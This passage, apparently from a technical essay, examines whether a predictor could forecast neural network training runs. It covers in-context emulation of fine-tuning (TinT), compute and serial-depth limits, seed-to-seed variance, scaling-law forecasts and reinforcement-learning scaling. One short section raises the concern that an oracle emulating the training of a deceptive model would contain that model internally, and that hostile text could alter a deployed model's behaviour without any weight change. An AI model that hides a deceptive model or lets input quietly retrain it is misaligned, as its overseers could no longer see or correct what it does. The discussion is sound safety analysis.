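The average scores after emulated and real fine-tuning are close, but the scores on individual tasks differ more. Using TinT to predict the scores after real fine-tuning would have given errors of 3.6 points on average, while fine-tuning itself moved the scores by only 4.9 points. On the MR film reviews, the emulation raised the score by five points, while real fine-tuning lowered it by one. Panigrahi and colleagues did not design TinT as a forecasting tool, and some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an approximate emulation can evidently train a useful model without giving the same result as the real run.

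With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, the average rose from 50.5 to 74.6 under real fine-tuning and to 76.4 under emulation. (The paper's text puts the emulation's gain at 12 to 16 points, which doesn't match these averages.)

All these experiments used three gradient steps or fewer, because each step makes TinT deeper and more steps would have required too much compute.

### The trained model exists inside the predictor

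Panigrahi and colleagues worried that a large model might train a smaller one internally on whatever text it receives. Harmful text from a user could then change a deployed model's behaviour without any change to its weights. They do not think TinT itself makes harm more likely, since its purpose is to fine-tune a model, which people could already do in the ordinary way.

TinT's output is the output of the model it has just trained. An Oracle that faithfully emulated the training of a deceptive model would likewise have that model's weights among its activations, and would have to run the model to report how it behaves. The safety researcher would avoid the actual training run, but the dangerous model would still exist inside the Oracle. A forecast that doesn't go through the training steps wouldn't have to create such a model.

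### Weights built by hand and weights found by training

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training might never find them. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied a very simple case, a single layer of linear attention trained on random least-squares problems. They proved that the best possible weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient to make progress more even across directions. For networks with several layers, they proved only that the loss is flat at certain weights that carry out several such steps, so training could settle there but might not.

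Experiments by von Oswald and colleagues support this. They trained a single layer on random problems with ten inputs and ten examples each, and its weights ended up essentially the same as those in their construction. Deeper networks learned to outperform plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers, a term from AI safety for trained models that run an optimisation. They expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

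Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from examples in its prompt. *Learning without training* (2025) reviews evidence that the examples mostly help the model retrieve abilities it already had. In one experiment, replacing the correct labels with random ones did not greatly reduce performance, which would be strange if the model were training on the examples.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked directly for the algorithm that language models use to predict sequences. They gave 12 models sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes in which each visible symbol depends on an unseen state. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions approached the best possible ones, but no single known algorithm matched their behaviour across all 75 versions of the task. The researchers narrowed the candidates to three classes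 and proved that a transformer can implement all of them, in some cases by emulating gradient descent, so the proofs couldn't settle which one the models used. Measurements of the activations suggested that the models used different methods for different versions of the task. Some early layers also contained information that later layers did not use, so finding traces of an algorithm in a network does not establish that the network relies on it.

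Other work since 2025 has mainly made the constructions more general. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) has a transformer write out the emulated model's new weights after every step and read them back before the next, so a single layer can take many steps. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) uses standard softmax attention instead of linear attention, and a classification problem instead of least squares. It reports that training a single layer to copy a gradient step brought the error close to zero. *DeepThink* (2026) describes a preprint in which Hu and colleagues built transformers that approximately emulate a library of algorithms, with the prompt selecting which one to run. The emulated models in the first two papers are regressions, much smaller than the language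 model inside TinT.

### The price in arithmetic

Two rules of thumb are enough to compare the compute used by a forecast and a training run. When a network reads or writes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training also computes the gradient, which takes about 4 more FLOP, for a total of 6 per parameter per token. Both rules leave out smaller computations, such as the comparisons between tokens in attention.

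Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2×10¹⁰ = 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP. If the predictor is a very large language model with 1 trillion active parameters (those it uses for any one token), it needs 2×10¹² FLOP for each token it reads or writes. It could therefore process 60 million tokens with the same compute as the training run.

The table compares several things the predictor might do. It assumes that training uses batches of 1 million tokens, which means 20,000 updates, and that the predictor can write one weight as one token.

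| What the predictor does | Tokens | Cost compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a forecast of 100,000 tokens | 10⁵ | 1/600 |
| Writes down the final weights | 10⁹ | 17 times |
| Reads the training data once | 2×10¹⁰ | 330 times |
| Writes down all the weights after every update | 2×10¹³ | 330,000 times |
| Writes down the result of every operation | 1.2×10²⁰ | 2 trillion times |

A network cannot feasibly emulate a training run by writing out every operation, one per token. Writing only the weights after each update, as in the chain-of-thought construction, takes far less compute but is still infeasible. Even if a predictor could determine the exact final weights, writing them down would take more compute than the run itself. Some networks output weights directly instead of as text, but they are surrogate models rather than emulators.

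Reading the training data also takes too much compute. A predictor with P active parameters uses 2P operations for each token it reads, while training a model with N parameters uses 6N operations per token. A predictor more than three times as large as the model therefore needs more compute to read all the training data than the model needs to train on it. In this example, the predictor could read at most 0.3 per cent of the data with the compute used for training.

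An emulation inside the network's activations, like TinT's, avoids most of the waste. Counted the same way, TinT uses about 4 billion FLOP per token, only about five times the 750 million needed to actually train a 125-million-parameter model. This count leaves out the extra tokens that hold the smaller model's weights. A better design might use less compute than TinT, but never less than the real training run.

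As runs get larger, a short forecast takes a smaller fraction of the compute needed for training. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data, the same 100,000-token forecast would take about one 600-millionth of the run's compute. These comparisons somewhat understate the forecast's share of chip time, because chips usually work less efficiently when they write one token at a time than when they train.

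### Where to keep a billion changing weights

An emulator must store the weights it is training. Many training programs also keep two running averages for every weight, so training a model with a billion weights can require storing and updating 3 billion numbers.

If a predictor represents each token at each layer as a list of 16,000 numbers, the activations for about 62,500 tokens can hold one copy of a billion weights. Some current models accept much longer inputs than that. The problem starts with the first update, because a transformer can't overwrite what it has already computed. It has to put the new weights in the next layers, and after a few updates it runs out of layers.

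A network with a simple structure takes fewer tokens to describe in a prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) proves that a fixed transformer can run another network from such a description if the network's weights consist of building blocks from a limited set. The description needs at most as many tokens as the sum of the ranks of the network's weight matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of simple patterns needed to add up to it. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, ten tokens are enough to describe it. If its rank is 1,000, it may take 1,000 tokens, and since each token is a list of several thousand numbers, the description saves nothing. Training is not guaranteed to produce weights with such a simple structure.

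### Thousands of updates in a fixed number of layers

Each update in a training run depends on the one before, so parallel chips can't do all the updates at once. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to measure this kind of dependence. Its measure, depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another when everything else happens in parallel. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because we can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two results. For one pass through Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bounds on depth range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

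Larger models are not much deeper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count depth slightly differently and find no open-source model that reasons in written text with a depth above 17,000. Depth has also grown slowly in recent years. The designs of the leading commercial models are secret, but Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current models are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, released in 2023.

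If the model in the billion-parameter run resembles the smallest Gemma 3, running it forward takes a depth of about 4,500, and computing the gradient takes at least about as much again. One update would then have a depth of about 9,000, and 20,000 updates would have a depth of about 180 million. A single pass through a predictor with a depth of 17,000 has room for about two updates.

These figures are for the straightforward computation, and a cleverer arrangement might be shallower. Chatziafratis and colleagues proved that one pass of gradient descent can be P-complete, which suggests that no general method would shorten the chain of sequential steps very much, although ordinary training may be easier than their worst case.

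A language model can get around the depth limit by writing tokens and reading them back, which lets its first layer continue from the result of its final layer. About 10,600 tokens would provide enough depth for the whole run, but they could not carry the changing weights from one stretch of reasoning to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries only about 17 bits, so 10,600 tokens carry about 180,000 bits, while a billion weights at 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits.

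Other designs could loosen this restriction by passing activations back instead of words. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, refines a passage of text over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 on its depth if people cannot interpret what passes between those steps, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. A depth of 608,016 would be enough for nearly 70 updates. Sheffield and colleagues expect that models which reason entirely in activations could be far deeper. The limit on sequential steps therefore comes from how developers build models today, and future models may not have it. They would still need computation for every operation they emulate.

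### What an affordable forecast has to leave out

A forecast that uses less compute than the training run has to compress the run. In the example, the predictor has to work from a description or a small sample of the data, represent a billion weights with far fewer features, and replace 20,000 updates with a much shorter argument about their end result.

How much the emulation loses depends on the question. A final score or a ranking may depend on only a few features of the run, while the trained model's word-for-word reply to one complaint can depend on the exact weights.

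The 2×10¹⁷ FLOP that the predictor uses on 100,000 tokens would be enough to train a model with 40 million parameters on 800 million tokens. The forecast is worth the compute only if the developer learns more from it about the billion-parameter run than they would from that small experiment.

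## What repeating the same run shows about chance

A forecast that compresses a training run leaves out most of its details, so its accuracy depends on how much those details affect the result. Researchers can measure this by repeating a run with one small detail changed. Almost any such change alters the exact weights but usually has little effect on the average score. The main exception is skills that appear in some runs but not others.

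### Changing a single weight

Kwok and colleagues isolated the effect of a tiny change with what they call a spawn-and-perturb experiment. They trained a network for a while, copied it and added a little noise to the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness fixed. Without the noise, the two copies end up identical, so any difference between them must come from the noise.

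The distance between the two sets of final weights doesn't reveal whether the networks ended up in the same valley of the loss. To find that out, the researchers also measure the loss barrier. They mix the final weights θ and θ′ in varying proportions and record how far the training loss of the mixture rises above that of the two networks:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

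Here α runs from 0 to 1. If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and an equal mixture of them has a loss of 0.93, the barrier is at least 0.8. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley.

The most detailed experiments used a 20-layer image classifier, trained for about 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the very start of training, changing one weight in one of two copies by roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of a typical starting weight was enough to leave a clear barrier between the trained copies, although their losses were nearly the same. Renumbering a network's neurons rearranges its weights without changing what it computes, so Kwok and colleagues also searched for a renumbering that would bring the copies together. The one they found did not lower the barrier. The copies had therefore probably learned different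 functions, although a better search might still find a renumbering that matches them.

This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes led to much smaller barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, after about 125 steps. Halfway through, only noise about a tenth as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate both reduced the early sensitivity, but together they did not remove it.

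Networks that have already been through a long training run are usually more stable. When the researchers fine-tuned an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after fully training it on 100 classes, noise of up to 1 per cent of the starting scale left no measurable barrier between the two copies. Their final weights still differed, by a distance of about 39 after the smallest change and about 40 after a change a thousand times larger. Both copies ended in the same valley but at different points, so even here a predictor could not get the exact weights from an approximate starting point.

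More pre-training does not always help. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Google's language model BERT that had been saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They suspect that long pre-training can make a model brittle, but did not establish the cause.

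### How this differs from textbook chaos

In a standard chaotic system, a small difference ε in the starting point grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a constant. If the difference grows tenfold every 1,000 steps, someone who measures the starting point ten times more precisely can predict 1,000 steps further ahead. This is why better measurements let forecasters predict the weather further ahead.

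Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, and the curves for small and large changes were almost indistinguishable. The researchers don't know what mechanism produces these curves. A more precise starting point therefore seems to help a predictor little unless it is exactly right.

Sensitivity does not by itself rule out a shortcut. If we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole part each time, tiny differences in the starting number soon dominate the result. Yet we can jump to step t by multiplying the starting number by 2ᵗ and dropping the whole part. A shortcut to the exact weights would likewise need the exact starting point, and an approximate emulation would not be enough. In TinT, for example, the simplified gradients change the weights at every step by far more than the one-weight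 change in these experiments.

### When the same seed gives a different run

Even the same code, data and seed do not always produce the same weights. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

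Graphics chips divide long sums among many small processors, and for some operations they combine the partial sums in whatever order the sums arrive. That order can vary from run to run, which makes the hardware non-deterministic. The resulting differences are tiny, but they are larger than the one-weight change that Kwok and colleagues found was enough to make two runs diverge. Jordan, whose repeated training runs provide most of the evidence below, found that changing the numerical precision of only the first training step had an effect similar to changing one weight.

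Developers can usually choose settings that fix the order of operations, though these often slow training somewhat. Kwok and colleagues used such settings. A predictor that emulates the run would then have to reproduce the hardware's rounding as well as the update formula. Without these settings, the seed does not determine a single exact outcome, and even running the training a second time would not reliably reproduce the weights.

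### Different answers, nearly the same score

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) had earlier studied how chance affects scores. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, and ran each setting 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 passes, the networks classified an average of 94.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly. The standard deviation between runs was 0.15 percentage points, or 15 images, but the best and worst of the 60,000 runs were 1.4 points apart.

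In a separate experiment with 128 passes, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen starting weight by 1.001 and left everything else the same. The altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14 per cent of the test images, almost as often as two networks with entirely different seeds, which disagreed on 5.19 per cent.

Knowing only part of the randomness also helps little in predicting the result of a long training run. Jordan used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations that training makes to the images. In runs of 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when all three varied. So a predictor that knew the data order but not the starting weights would face about as much uncertainty as one that knew neither. In much shorter runs, fixing part of the randomness did reduce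 the spread.

A simple example shows how about 500 answers can change between runs while the score typically changes by only about 20 images. Suppose every trained network classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 images correctly, and each of the other 1,000 is an independent coin toss between the right answer and one wrong answer. Two networks will then disagree on about 500 images, or 5 per cent. Each network gets about 500 of the difficult images right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16 images. Average accuracy is therefore 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

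Real images have different probabilities, but the calculation is the same. If a share εᵢ of runs gets image i wrong, and the errors on different images are independent, the variance of the error rate on n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the networks trained for 64 passes, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. Jordan also checked individual pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2 per cent of the networks classified the first image correctly and 60.7 per cent the second. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent would get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. Among the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

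Because the errors are independent, most of the difference between seeds is luck with the particular test images. Jordan split the test set in half and selected the quarter of runs that scored best on one half. Those runs scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. He estimated that the standard deviation between runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited test set. Training many networks and keeping the one with the best test score therefore gains almost nothing on new images.

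For a long, stable run like this, a predictor can give one number for the average score and expect to be close. For an individual answer it can only give a probability, such as a 36.2 per cent chance that the network gets this image right. It can also estimate the spread without repeating the run. In tasks with two classes, Jordan proved that the variance of the test score is approximately

error rate / 2n

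if two conditions hold. There must be little difference in true quality between runs, and the networks must be well calibrated as a group, meaning that about 30 per cent of the images that 30 per cent of networks label "cat" really are cats. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 images, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points, as in the coin-toss example. Across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10, its predictions fitted the measured spread with an R² of 0.996.

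### When the average is less stable

Some training runs do differ in real quality. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points, for several of Jordan's experiments. The last column excludes the chance variation caused by a limited test set. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and MRPC is a set of sentence pairs that the model has to judge as paraphrases or not.

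| Training | Spread on the test set | Estimated spread in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Short runs vary in quality because they stop before the networks have settled. Fine-tuning the larger BERT model is known to be unstable, and its test accuracy can differ by more than 15 points between seeds. In these cases it makes sense to train several times and keep the best model.

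The spread also depends on the test data. Jordan took 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The spread in true quality was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. Two other test sets unlike the training data also gave a larger spread, and Jordan does not know why. A forecast of how a model will perform in unfamiliar conditions therefore needs a wider margin of error than a forecast of its ordinary test score.

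Language models show a similar contrast between individual predictions and the average. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used PolyPythia, a suite of small language models with ten seeds for each size. They compared five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. To measure how far two models' predictions differ, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

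Σ p(s) log( p(s) / q(s) )

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities the two models give to the next token s. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. If they agree completely, it is zero.

The models began with nearly equal probabilities for all tokens. Between steps 16 and 256, their predictions became very similar, because all the models were learning how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000, as the models started to use context, their predictions diverged again. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest ones finished about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell steadily throughout, so the models were improving even while their predictions diverged.

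Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds agreed best on common words and function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the beginning. A completed run can therefore be a fairly good guide to how a run with another seed will predict common words, but a worse guide for rare ones. The trend towards agreement in larger models is encouraging for forecasting, though the largest model in the study was small by current standards.

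### Skills that only some seeds learn

An average varies much more when errors share a cause than when they are independent. If the 1,000 difficult images in the coin-toss example all depended on a single toss, a network would score either 90 or 100 per cent, and the standard deviation would be 5 points instead of 0.16. Something similar happens when a network needs one skill to answer a whole group of questions.

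In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the scores formed two groups, with some networks able to handle the longer numbers and others mostly failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Researchers who train only one model at each size could easily see a sudden jump instead, if one run happens to fail and the run at the next size happens to succeed.

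A model must still be large enough to learn the skill. In one series of models, success first became possible at three layers, and then mostly became gradually more likely as layers were added. A developer who tries a single seed at three layers and sees it fail might wrongly conclude that the model is too small.

Some researchers have argued that sudden jumps come from scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, based on the loss on the token each model found hardest. The two groups remained, so although the scoring method can exaggerate a jump, it doesn't explain this one.

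For larger language models, the researchers approximated repeated runs by randomising the last layers of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and training them further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, the versions of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached about 25 per cent or more on the same mixture. This is weaker evidence than repeating the whole training would give, because all 80 versions shared most of their starting weights.

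An accurate forecast of a model's score on sentences like those in training may not show which rule the model learned. In one grammar experiment, researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fit two different rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the simpler one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question begins with "Does", but the simpler rule produces one that begins with "Doesn't". Both rules score about 100 per cent on sentences like those in training. On sentences that separate the rules, most of the six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, although the models differed only in their random seed.

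Even a correct forecast of every run's ordinary test score in this experiment would not show which rule a given model had learned. The training loss doesn't reveal such a split either. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the distribution of losses across the 80 versions had a single smooth peak, even though the MMLU results formed separate groups.

### Why the timing of a skill is random

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The study examined saved versions of the Pythia language models, again with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it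 earlier on average.

Shortly before a model succeeded, its attention was spread almost evenly over the preceding text. Shortly afterwards, some of its attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, had focused on the few tokens that mattered. The researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version into the earlier one without changing its weights. This recovered most of the improvement. The earlier version could already do much of the remaining work but had not yet learned which tokens to attend to. The method needs the later version, so it can explain a jump after it happens but can't predict when one will happen.

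To study the search more closely, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which each output is the parity of 3 of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped suddenly whenever the network found the right bits for one of the outputs. Networks trained with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. This fits the earlier proofs about parity, which show that the gradient carries almost no information about which inputs matter.

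Networks with more attention heads did better, perhaps because each head is a separate chance to learn the right pattern. If each head had an independent 5 per cent chance of learning it during training, a network with 8 heads would succeed 34 per cent of the time and one with 32 heads 81 per cent. The probability would rise gradually with size, as in the addition experiment, even though each network either learns the pattern or doesn't. The real process is probably more complicated, and the study covers only simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

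### Deriving the noise floor

Differences between seeds limit how accurately anyone can forecast a single run without using its exact randomness. Let μ be the average score of a training recipe over all seeds, and σ the standard deviation. If someone forecasts the score f, the squared error averaged over seeds is

(f − μ)² + σ²

If a forecaster predicts the average perfectly, f equals μ and the first term is zero. Its typical error is then σ, the noise floor, which is about 0.15 points for Jordan's long CIFAR-10 runs. Only a predictor that uses the run's own randomness, as exact emulation does, could do better.

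Running the recipe once with another seed would predict a run's score less accurately than the recipe's average score would. Both runs differ from the average by chance, so the variance of the difference between them is 2σ², and the typical error is √2 × 0.15, or about 0.21 points, compared with 0.15 when predicting from the average. A good enough forecaster could therefore predict a run's score more accurately than a full rehearsal of the run could.

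Researchers can lower the floor by asking for the average of several runs. The average of ten runs has a standard deviation of σ/√10, or about 0.05 points here. A larger test set also lowers the floor, because luck on individual images affects the score less. Jordan's figures imply that with ten times as many test images, the floor for a single run would be about 0.06 points. More test images would not reduce the spread of 0.033 points that comes from real differences in quality between runs.

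Noise also affects rankings. Suppose one recipe scores 0.1 points higher than another on average, and each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better recipe will win a comparison of single runs only about 68 per cent of the time. A forecaster who always knows which recipe is better would appear to be wrong in almost a third of such tests. If the average difference were 0.5 points, the better recipe would win about 99 per cent of the time.

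The highest R² a forecaster of averages can reach depends on how much the recipes differ. The limit is V/(V + σ²), where V is the variance of the recipes' true averages. With σ at 0.15 points, the limit is 0.8 if the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and 0.5 if they have a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Even excellent forecasts can therefore have a low R² when the recipes' true averages are close together.

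For a skill that only some seeds learn, the average is a poor forecast. If 60 per cent of runs score 100 and the rest score 0, the average is 60 and the noise floor is 49 points. A forecast of 60 minimises the expected squared error, but it is always wrong by at least 40 points. A more useful forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of success and the score to expect if the run succeeds. To check that probability, we would have to repeat the run with many seeds, or collect many forecasts of 60 per cent and see whether about 60 per cent of those runs succeed.

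## Extrapolating from smaller runs and from the start of a run

Extrapolating from smaller runs or from the start of the same run predicts the loss well. Test scores and rewards are harder to predict, and warnings that a run is about to fail have been reliable only in small controlled experiments.

### Fitting a scaling law

A simple scaling law relates the final loss L to the training compute C:

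L(C) = E + A/C^α

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term shrinks as compute grows, and α determines how quickly.

Suppose we train three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and get losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.72. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.80 and the second by 0.48, which is 0.6 times as much. Under the formula this ratio is constant, so the total of all drops, including future ones, is 0.80/(1 − 0.6) = 2. The loss therefore approaches E = 4 − 2 = 2, which makes A = 2 and α about 0.22. A run with 10,000 units is four tenfold steps above the smallest one, so we predict a loss of 2 + 2 × 0.6⁴, or about 2.26.

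Three results always fit a formula with three unknowns exactly, so the fit can't be used to check whether the formula is right. The forecast is also sensitive to chance variation in the results. If the third loss had been 2.73 instead of 2.72, the forecast would have been 2.29, so an error of 0.01 in that loss would have become an error of 0.03 in the forecast. Researchers therefore usually fit more than three runs.

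The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a law of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and reported that it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using partial results from that run. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training details.

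### From the loss to a test score

Most people who use a model care about what it can do, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to predict scores on individual tests for two versions of the open language model OLMo 2. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion.

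They trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. The whole ladder took less than 1 per cent of the compute of the two large runs. The forecast then has two steps. One formula predicts the task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

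L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Another formula converts the task loss into accuracy. It is an S-shaped curve, because a weak model guesses at random and a strong one approaches 100 per cent:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Bhagia and colleagues fit every letter in these formulas except N, D and L to the ladder models, separately for each test. When they predicted accuracy directly from N and D, without the intermediate step, the average error was more than 30 points, compared with about 4 points for the two-step method. The table gives the two-step errors as a percentage of the actual score.

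| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 9.4 | 11.4 |
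| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 16.9 | 17.5 |

The forecasts for the two ARC tests went wrong in the first step, which predicted too high a task loss and so too low a score. Replacing the task loss with the ordinary loss on web text cut the error on ARC-Challenge to 1.4 per cent for the smaller target model, but raised the error on MMLU to 5.0 per cent for the larger one. A forecaster would have to choose between the two losses before the large model existed. Bhagia and colleagues found that tests whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten saved versions of their largest ladder model tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82, so these fluctuations can serve as a warning.

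The forecasts also depend on the test's format. In these experiments the researchers checked which answer's text the model assigned the highest probability. When the question instead lists the options and the model has to reply with a letter, models show little ability until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder that stops at 1.3 billion would provide no trend to extrapolate.

### How often task forecasts fail

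Bhagia and colleagues chose eight tests and left out two whose results were too noisy. Performance seems harder to predict across a wider selection. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the remaining tasks, larger models did worse, improved and then declined, showed no trend, varied too much for a trend to be useful, or improved suddenly.

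The 39 per cent is the share of tasks where accuracy lies close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. It does not measure how far off a forecast for a large model would have been. Some of the sudden jumps might follow an S-shaped curve, which a ladder could capture if it had models on both sides of the steep part. If all its models lie below the steep part, they give no sign of the jump. When only some seeds learn the skill, even a good curve gives only the probability that a run will learn it.

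Small changes in the set-up can alter the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better. CommonsenseQA showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices.

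Part of the problem is comparing models with different training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, when the training data stay the same, the loss in pretraining (the long initial training run on general text) tracks capability across changes in model size, settings, architecture and how text is split into tokens. Developers can therefore predict the results of scaling up a fixed data mixture more easily than the effects of a new mixture.

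Choosing between mixtures is a ranking problem. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 text collections at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested how well the small models predicted which collection would be better for the largest. Predicting the better collection took far less compute for MMLU and ARC than for HellaSwag, and SocialIQA was difficult to predict at every size.

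This is nearly the opposite of the ladder results, where SocialIQA was among the most predictable tests and ARC was the worst. The reason may be that the ladder results concern scores, while these concern rankings. A forecast within two points of a SocialIQA score doesn't help in choosing between collections whose scores differ by less than that. And a method that underestimates every ARC score by a similar amount can still rank the collections correctly.

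### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, language models usually get further training, much of which is now reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. An ordinary scaling law fits the success rate badly here, because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, uses an S-shaped curve instead:

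R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on questions held out from training, R₀ is its starting value and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply R rises. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that the work behind this curve used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one graphics chip for over 45 years. The formula lets developers compare training recipes by their ceiling as well as their speed, which is useful because a recipe that improves a model quickly may have a low ceiling.

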